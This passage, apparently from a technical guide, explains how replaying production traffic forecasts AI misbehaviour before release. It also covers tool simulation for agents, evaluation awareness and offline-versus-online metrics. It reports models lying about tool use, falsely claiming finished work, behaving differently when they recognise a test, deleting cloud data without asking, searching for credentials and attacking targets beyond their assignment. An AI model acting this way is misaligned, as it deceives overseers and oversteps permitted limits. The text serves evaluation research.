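3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that the team wasn't tracking.
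4. The team adds any new faults to its list, freezes the grading prompt for each one, and counts how often each fault occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on the candidate's real traffic and compares the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a customer sent the support assistant three messages about a late parcel, and the team sampled the second. The candidate receives the first message, the incumbent's reply and the second message, then writes its own answer. The graders judge only that answer.

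The team freezes the graders so that a change in them isn't mistaken for a change in the model. It then scores the forecasts to check whether the audit missed an important kind of fault, whether each known fault became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the actual ones.

### Forecasting twenty kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. An LLM judge based on GPT-5 did the grading.

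The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the researchers registered them before looking at the outcomes, whereas they made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, improved the replay environment after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered the final set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team inspected the results. They also corrected two data errors after seeing the GPT-5.4 outcomes, and both corrections made replay look less accurate compared with the alternatives.

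One alternative was OpenAI's existing test of hard prompts, which are production requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Models fail more often on these prompts than in production. GPT-5 failed on 24% of the hard harassment prompts but produced harassment in only 0.03% of production replies. A team can still use the hard prompts to predict whether a new model will misbehave more or less than the last one.

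Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the production rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). The difference is five cases that only replay got right. Three of those involved extremism, where every model had passed all the hard prompts, so the prompts couldn't predict any change. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

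Before release, a team knows which changes the replay predicts but not which rates will actually change a lot. By the rounded rates in Williams and colleagues' tables, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those. One of the two misses was GPT-5.2's rate of helping with violent wrongdoing, which rose by a quarter when replay had predicted it would fall by more than half.

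### Why replay didn't beat a forecast of no change

The researchers also compared replay with the assumption that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Overall, replay was no better ($p=0.66$). The table shows five of the 20 categories, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in production | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
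| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the large rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it predicted that fabricated facts would become much rarer, and they became more common. The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. A team that compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's production rate would have expected this fault to almost disappear, but it more than tripled.

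The overall comparison depends heavily on a few common faults because of how the researchers scored the forecasts. If a fault occurs in $K$ of $N$ production replies and the forecast rate is $p$, the penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

The penalty is lowest when $p$ equals the observed rate. The same proportional error is penalized more when the fault is common, because $K$ is larger. Replay did much worse than the no-change forecast on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but much better on lying about tools. Across the other 17 categories, its gains and losses almost cancelled out.

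Assuming that a candidate's rates will match the current model's works well when the two models behave alike, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did in many categories. Replay was closer to the true rate than this no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The no-change forecast also can't help decide whether to release a candidate, because it predicts the same rates for every candidate.

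OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times across the releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast would correlate well, because the faults ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies and common faults usually stay common.

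The audit for new faults has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the researchers ran it retrospectively on replayed conversations, but this was an easy case because the fault was relatively common in that model. For GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of fault in about 700,000 production conversations. They concluded that none occurred more than about three times per 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit never misses a fault that appears at least ten times.

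### Separating environment error from input error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from production, which is *environment error*, or because users send the new model different requests, which is *input error*. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running one extra replay after release. Write $r(X\to Y)$ for the rate of a fault when model $X$ answers conversations from model $Y$'s traffic, and $r(X)$ for its rate when $X$ is in production. For GPT-5.4 and its predecessor,

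$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{input error}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment error}}$$

The left side compares the forecast with the outcome. The environment term compares GPT-5.4's replies to its own traffic in the replay with its replies to the same traffic in production, so only the environment differs. The input term keeps the model and environment fixed and varies the source of the conversations.

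The two errors can partly cancel out. If the environment halves the measured rate of a fault and the older requests raise it by 50%, the forecast is 75% of the true rate. That looks fairly accurate, even though the environment alone is off by a factor of two.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came from the environment, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the production service, which they have since fixed. "Checking that the tested system is the one users get" describes this kind of mismatch.

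Input error may have been small because users made similar requests of successive GPT-5 models. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting it to stay small after a big change in what a product can do. If a new version of the support assistant can cancel orders, last month's conversations will contain few requests that test how it handles cancellations.

A team can measure input error only after release, but it can measure environment error beforehand by replaying the incumbent on its own traffic, then use that replay as the baseline for the candidate. Suppose the incumbent produces a fault 40 times per 100,000 replies in production but 20 times in replay, and the candidate produces it 30 times in replay. The candidate seems to reduce the fault by a quarter if its replay rate is compared with the incumbent's production rate. But its rate is 50% higher than the incumbent's in replay, which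 suggests a production rate of about 60. This correction works if the replay environment changes both models' fault rates by the same proportion.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this comparison. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as dishonesty. By comparing replays of the two models, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content and 30% fewer false claims of completed work, among other changes. OpenAI tested each category at a 10% false-alarm rate without correcting for the number of categories, so a few of the predicted changes could be due to chance.

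In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI couldn't fairly score its earlier forecasts because it had changed the replay system too much since making them. A team can avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and environment working until it has scored the forecasts that depend on them.

### Simulating tools for agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions change things outside the conversation. If the support assistant replayed a refund request with live tools, it could pay the customer twice. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Recreating their earlier state is often impractical, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the replay is meant to predict.

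Williams and colleagues had another LLM write the tools' responses. To make those responses realistic, they gave this simulator four things:

- The original conversation, so an identical tool call could get the same result, including any error.
- The code as it was at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other conversations.
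- Read-only access to network services.

They tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 received the shared opening of a task followed by two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four, it picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

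A result near 50% means this discriminator couldn't reliably tell the continuations apart, but a better one might. In tests of later models, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the real continuation about 58% of the time. The tasks and models had also changed, so the higher accuracy may not be due to a stronger discriminator. The simulation is also likely to be least accurate when the candidate does something the original model never tried, because the original conversation has no matching tool results.

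A simulation that looks realistic is useful only if faults occur in it at realistic rates. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in real use. In one test on a new model, the method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored staff use of the model, though the card omits both figures.

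OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. An automated monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's for actions of this kind. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a difference that large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

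### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model detects it is being tested. If the model then acts differently, the test no longer predicts its behaviour with users. It may be unusually careful because it expects to be graded, or careless because it expects its actions to have no real effects.

Replay should make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested, because the requests come from real users. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read complete conversations and classified each as a test or as real use. Monitors also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for *metagaming* (any reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee it).

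| | Real traffic | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classified the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Reasoning showed metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Real and replayed conversations were bound to look somewhat similar, because they begin with the same kind of user messages and differ only in how the last reply was produced.

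These results show that replayed chats look much more like real use than conventional tests do, but not that GPT-5.2 behaves differently in conventional tests. The detector had to answer a direct question about each conversation, and a model in the middle of a task may never consider that question. For example, the detector classified every SWE-bench run as a test, but the model's own reasoning showed metagaming in only 29% of those runs.

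Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In Williams and colleagues' study, a monitor rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly metagaming affected the model's decisions. The average was 73 in tests designed to tempt the model to cheat and 0.08 in real traffic. But the monitor inferred this from the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused a decision. To measure the effect directly, a team would have to run the same tasks with and without the signs of a test and compare the model's behaviour.

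Replays with simulated tools may be easier for a model to recognise as tests. In the GPT-6 Astra replay, 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's showed evaluation awareness in their reasoning, against 0.76% in the original traffic. A mixture of models produced that traffic, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the simulation. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness doesn't explain Astra's better result, but awareness that Astra left out of its reasoning still could. The monitor also relied on the models' reasoning to judge misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra's was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, which could explain some of the fall in flags.

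Outside evaluators have found such results hard to interpret. In tests by the safety group Apollo Research, Astra stated awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. In simulated security tasks run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, and it often considered that the environment might be fake. The institute couldn't tell whether this affected its actions. It noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going beyond their assignments, so a model's belief that it is in a test doesn't make its misconduct harmless.

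### Users who can't answer back

A replay normally stops after one reply. Suppose the candidate asks for an order number where the incumbent guessed which order the customer meant. The replay ends with that question, so the team can't learn whether customers would answer it or give up. The earlier replies in the conversation also came from the incumbent, so if the candidate flatters users a little more with each turn, a single reply may not show how much the flattery increases.

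In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts of misbehaviour rates. That result doesn't show whether one reply is enough to judge if users solve their problems. OpenAI advises that tests of long-running agents should match the length of real tasks.

Replay reduces the traffic term in the gap between gate score and production value, and also the system term if the replay environment matches production. It does not reduce the judge and benefit terms. OpenAI could have replayed thousands of conversations through the sycophantic GPT-4o update and still released it if neither the graders nor the audit treated flattery as a fault.

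### Traffic a team can't replay

The forecasts also apply only to the kind of traffic in the sample. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, API requests, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers and the coding product Codex. Such filtering can bias the results (see "Confirming the drop in production and the gate's power to see it"). A support team that couldn't replay attachments, for example, couldn't use the replay to test how the candidate reads photographs of damaged goods.

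Some exclusions protect privacy. The ChatGPT study used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the replay. Removing those details can distort the results. OpenAI suspected that the removal had caused some responses to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, possibly more for one model than for the other.

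Outside auditors don't have access to private traffic. They can replay public chats, but Sheahan and Carroll found that public chats gave much worse forecasts of agent-related faults.

### How many conversations to replay

To detect a rise in common faults, a replay needs no more requests than a paired golden set, such as the 680 or so calculated earlier for a three-point drop. Detecting a rise in rare faults takes far more. For example, a rise from 20 to 30 faults per 100,000 replies takes about 310,000 replies from each version to detect. Running both versions on the same requests hardly reduces that number, unless they tend to fail on the same requests.

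Random replay is impractical for finding very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% would require replaying about 30 million conversations.

A team can find somewhat rarer faults by replaying more of the conversations where those faults seem likely, then use inverse-probability weighting to estimate their overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this as future work. The method would still miss a fault that no stored conversation triggers, as can happen when the candidate has a new tool.

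Teams therefore still need stress tests for rare, serious harms. In these tests, people or other models create situations designed to make the candidate fail, such as a customer pretending to own someone else's account. The tests can show that a failure is possible while the team still has time to fix it. OpenAI also built stress tests from failures during internal use of a long-running agent, and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

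## Separating several causes in one incident

A worse version can still reach users after a replay and stress tests, often because several faults have each raised its score a little. To separate these faults, the team reruns the comparison between the candidate and the incumbent, changing one thing each time and recording how much the candidate's lead changes. Williams and colleagues split the error of their replay forecasts in a similar way. The incident below is invented to keep the numbers simple.

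### From the alarm to the verdict

A team gives its support assistant a new model and a rewritten prompt. This candidate version scores 2.0 points higher than the incumbent in offline evaluation, so the team releases it to a random half of customers. Human agents soon complain that the assistant is handing more customers over to them. After three weeks, 67% of the candidate's customers have solved their problem, compared with 70% of the incumbent's, with 16,800 customers in each group. The split of users matches the plan, so the team trusts the A/B test. It moves everyone back to the incumbent and saves the candidate's build, settings and logs.

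The lead went from +2.0 at the gate to −3.0 among customers, which leaves 5.0 points to explain. In each offline run, both versions answer the same 4,000 requests, and each run keeps the changes made in the runs before it:

| Run | Candidate's lead | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: golden items, test build, LLM judge | +2.0 | |
| Fresh parallel items | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random sample of current traffic | 0.0 | 1.0 |
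| Served system | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| People grade the replies | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Customers' task completion | −3.0 | 1.0 |

The replies suggest why the lead moved. Engineers had tuned the new prompt on the golden items for weeks. Current traffic contains many long conversations, which the golden set barely covers and the candidate handles badly. The fingerprints show that the candidate ran at a higher temperature in production than in the test build. The judge passed more of the candidate's wrong replies because they were longer and more fluent. Graders also passed some replies that were correct but had so many steps that customers gave up.

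The last share is the hardest to interpret, because the offline results are measured per reply and the A/B test results per customer. If solving a problem takes three good replies in a row, a fall from 90% to 88% good replies lowers completion from 73% to 68%. Some or all of the last share could therefore come from measuring customers instead of replies, even if the rubric is sound.

These runs show which part of the gate to repair, but not whether the new model or the new prompt made the product worse. To find that out, the team also runs the old model with the new prompt and the new model with the old prompt. GitHub tested prompt revisions and model upgrades separately before combining them, and recorded the prompt, model, dataset version and configuration of every run.

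### How certain the shares are

If paired outcomes differ on 10% of 4,000 items, each lead has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.10/4000}$, or 0.5 percentage points. A share is the difference between two leads, so its standard error is 0.7 points if the two runs use different requests. A one-point share then has a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.4 points.

The team therefore can't be sure that tuning on the golden items contributed to the gap, or that the change to current traffic did. It can be fairly sure that the two together did, because their combined share is 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.4. The whole gap is 5.0 points, with an interval from 3.6 to 6.4.

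The team can get more precise results by sending the same traffic sample through the test build and the served system, then having people grade the served replies. If the served system changes the comparison on 3% of requests, the standard error of its share is about 0.3 points, and the interval runs from about 0 to 1.0 points. If human grading changes the comparison on 10% of requests, the interval for the judge's share runs from 0.5 to 2.5 points.

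The team would need about 15,700 requests in each of two separate runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a one-point share from zero. Human grading is already expensive with 4,000 requests, since two versions produce 8,000 replies. With 200 requests per run, the standard error of a share is about 3 points, so the team could detect only a very large fault.

### Repeating the runs in another order

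Each cause's share also depends on the order of the changes. Starting again from the +1.0 lead on fresh items, the team has people grade the replies first, then switches to the served system, and changes the requests last. The lead falls from +1.0 to +0.5, then to 0.0, then to −2.0.

| Cause | Share when traffic changes first | Share when the grader changes first | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current traffic | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0–2.0 |
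| Served system | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LLM judge | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5–1.5 |

The three shares add up to 3.0 points in either order, but one point is attributed to traffic in one order and to the judge in the other. The judge makes most of its mistakes on long conversations, and the fresh items include few long conversations because the team wrote them in the style of the golden set. That point appears only when long conversations and the LLM judge occur together, so it can't be attributed to either cause alone. The team should report the range. Task completion has to come last in any order, because only real customers using the served system can produce it.

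The range also affects which repairs to choose. In the test build, human grading of the fresh items still gives the candidate a lead of +0.5, and the LLM judge gives 0.0 on current traffic. With both current traffic and human grading, the lead is −1.5, three standard errors below zero. Repairing only the items or only the judge wouldn't have clearly shown that the candidate is worse than the incumbent. The decision is to keep the incumbent, add long conversations to the golden set, recheck the judge on them, correct the temperature and test whether customers can follow the instructions.

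### Which checks come first

Rolling back comes first because it limits the harm and is easy to undo. It is also a rough test, since completion will stay low if the cause affects both versions. When the harm is mild, the team can leave 1% of customers on the candidate to keep collecting outcomes.

The served system comes next, even though its share was the smallest in the example, because the check reuses existing items and a fault there would distort every later measurement based on production replies. The data come before the judge because people need to grade replies to the right requests; on the fresh items in the example, the judge looked better than it was. The rubric comes last because the team can't compare rubric scores with outcomes until it knows that the judge applies the rubric correctly.

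Li and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite order for their engagement score at Meta. They check whether the label used for training represents the product outcome, then whether the scorer responds to real differences between candidates, and then the test cases and the calibration. They reason that calibration can't repair a label that measures the wrong thing. That order suits the design of a new gate, but during an incident the time each check takes matters more. Rerunning the golden items may take an afternoon, while a study of customer outcomes may take several weeks. The team also shouldn't stop at the first fault it finds, since the wrong temperature explained only half a point out of five.

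| Symptom | Likely cause | Cheapest test | Result that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality stays low after rollback | A change that affects both versions | Run the incumbent on saved and current requests | It scores as well as before on both |
| Bad replies cluster by server, session or app version | Served system differs from test build | Send golden items through production | Same lead, and no suspect component in the fingerprints |
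| Losses cluster in one language, task or length | Coverage gap | Map random traffic onto golden items | Every large slice has items, and reweighting keeps the lead |
| The lead is larger on items nobody has checked recently | Staleness | Relabel a random sample | The lead survives the corrections |
| The candidate leads only on old or public items | Contamination or repeated tuning | Run fresh parallel items | Same lead on fresh items |
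| People reject replies the judge passes | Judge error | Grade both versions' replies blind | The judge's error rates are the same for both |
| Graders pass the replies, but customers come back | The rubric misses a need | Compare scores with later outcomes | The higher-scoring version also has better outcomes |

A result in the last column rules out a cause only if the measurement is precise enough. With two separate sets of 200 items, the measured lead can stay the same even if the true lead has shifted by about six points in either direction.

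### Testing the gate over many releases

One incident can't show how often the gate is wrong. For that, the team needs two numbers for each release: the offline change $x$, which is the candidate's lead at the gate, and the online change $y$, which is its lead in the A/B test. It plots one point per release and fits a line:

$$y=a+bx$$

Suppose $a=-0.8$ and $b=0.5$. A candidate that ties with the incumbent offline then loses 0.8 points online on average, and a candidate needs a 1.6-point offline lead to break even. The example candidate, which led by 2.0 points offline, should have gained about 0.2 points online. If most releases fall within 1.5 points of the line, a result of −3.0 suggests that something unusual went wrong with this release.

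The team also needs to count wrong decisions, because a line can fit well overall while the gate gets many close cases wrong. Online results are uncertain, so the count should separate clear contradictions from cases where the A/B test was inconclusive. In 113 comparisons, Li and colleagues' corrected score never predicted the wrong direction. The A/B tests confirmed 58 of its 75 definite predictions and were inconclusive on the other 17, but the score missed 10 of the 68 clear online changes.

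A few releases give only a rough estimate of the correlation between offline and online results. With 20 releases, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.77. Noise also lowers the observed correlation. If sampling error makes up half the variance in the online results, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.42. The offline numbers must come from the gate as it was before each A/B test, since a team that revises the gate after seeing the outcomes can make its past record look better than it was.

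### Booking.com and other recommender systems

The travel site Booking.com published such a record in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019). The paper compares models that had proved their value in randomised trials with proposed replacements. For each pair, it plots the relative change in an offline accuracy measure against the relative change in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book. Data Science Central's *Surprise* gives the correlation as −0.1 for 23 classifiers and rankers. If each is one independent comparison, the 90% interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, so the study found no relationship but couldn't exclude a modest one.

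The researchers suggest several explanations. A product may have little left to gain from better predictions, and very accurate predictions can unsettle customers. A model can also increase clicks, a stand-in for the goal, without increasing bookings. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on screen. Users clicked to compare them, but fewer booked because they had so many near-identical choices.

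Another explanation is that old and new models often agree. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, describes a model that is right 80% of the time and a successor that fixes half its errors but adds new ones in 5% of cases. Only about 15% of cases get a different result, which makes any benefit hard to detect among all users. Slower predictions can also reduce conversion, which an accuracy score does not measure. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a blog summary of the study, reports a drop in conversion of about 0.5% when delay increased by about 30%.

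*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) quotes Netflix researchers who had not found offline experiments "as highly predictive of A/B test outcomes as we would like." The simulations in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) were more encouraging, although each further offline gain brought a smaller online gain.

Amazon's product search shows that an offline score can predict online results well. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of ranking models by mixing both models' results on one page and counting the units customers bought. The best offline measures picked the better model in 94% of all pairs, and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a significant online difference. Those measures used purchases as labels,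 which are closely related to the online outcome, and covered about two million queries that the researchers replayed soon after customers typed them.

When Wang and colleagues replaced purchases with estimated purchase probabilities, agreement fell to between 62% and 78%. Yet the probability-based measures were slightly better at detecting statistically significant differences between models. So a gate can become more sensitive to differences but less reliable for choosing the better version.

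Whether a model seems better or worse can also depend on which outcome is measured. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports a test that divided users of the shopping site OTTO among five versions of a recommender. Versions with higher Recall@20, which measures how many relevant products appear among the top 20, got more clicks but a lower conversion rate. Each version had about 5.3 million impressions, but five versions provide only weak evidence about how another would behave.

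Two reports suggest that offline evaluation can predict production results. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) found that replay predicted almost exactly how often a shopping feature would appear, which the system controls directly, but its accuracy varied for other metrics. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026), from a delivery service, reports that offline ranking gains from earlier models had "consistently translated into online wins", but does not state how many releases that covers.

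### Records from language model products

The evidence for language models is newer and mixed. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline benchmarks with A/B results for 20 candidate models that suggest code edits. None of the correlations it shows remained significant after correction for the number tested. Most of them used only 8 to 10 experiments, too few to show that the benchmarks are useless.

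Candidates that scored higher on a set of simulated editing sessions tended to have more suggestions accepted but also more dismissed, so the score may partly reflect how often a model makes suggestions. A test based on suggestions that users had previously accepted or rejected looked more promising, because candidates that did well on it tended to have fewer dismissals in both phases of the project.

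The final Copilot model also shows how an offline gain can disappear. It solved 82.3% of multi-line completion problems, compared with 75.9% for its predecessor. In an A/B test of the model alone, users dismissed 12% more suggestions, and the amount of accepted code still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13%. When the model was combined with four changes to how the editor requested and displayed suggestions, dismissals were 10% lower than in the control group, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a separate test with the model held fixed, hiding suggestions that users had already ignored cut dismissals by 22%.

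Part of the mismatch arose because the offline and online tests used different baselines. The offline test compared the new model with the old editing model alone, while the control group in the online test also had a separate model for code completion. A team should check that both tests use the same baseline before it looks for a subtler fault.

Li and colleagues have a larger record, with 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. They tested their score against five other evaluators in use at Meta, a mix of LLM judges and rule-based checks, on 157 of these comparisons. About 73% of their score's definite predictions were right, against 45% for the best of the others, and the worst made no correct predictions. The figures for two of the five are approximate because the researchers read them from screenshots.

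A record like this also lets a team test changes to a gate. Li and colleagues found that continuing 250 conversations for three simulated turns predicted online results better than scoring 1,000 conversations once, with the same number of scoring calls. But they chose the number of turns using the same experiments they used to measure the improvement. In a related comparison on a broader set of experiments, the gain from simulated turns was smaller and could have been zero.

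### Candidates that never reach production

These records leave out the candidates that never got an A/B test. Suppose a gate releases every candidate with a positive offline change, and offline and online changes are normally distributed, average zero and have a correlation of 0.6. For every 1,000 candidates:

| | Better online | Worse online |
|---|---|---|
| Gate releases | 352 | 148 |
| Gate blocks | 148 | 352 |

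The team can count the 148 bad releases, but it never learns about the 148 improvements it blocked. The gate also removes the lower half of the offline scores, which reduces the correlation among released candidates to about 0.41. A low correlation in a release record is therefore weaker evidence against a gate than it looks. The slope of the fitted line doesn't change in this example, because the gate selects only on the offline score and the relationship is linear.

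Stopping A/B tests early also removes results from the analysis. The Copilot team ran 24 candidates in A/B tests but stopped four early, mostly after clear regressions, so its analysis of the other 20 leaves out some of the worst failures. The team also reports the same results it used to choose which model to ship, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Li and colleagues likewise analysed only completed experiments and say they can't tell how often their score would discard a candidate that would have helped users.

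To fill in the bottom row of the table, the team can send a random tenth of blocked candidates to small A/B tests. Of 50 such candidates, about 15 would beat the incumbent. That 30% estimate has a margin of error of about 13 points, but without the tests the team would have no estimate. Candidates that failed a safety check should stay blocked, so the estimate covers only those rejected on quality.
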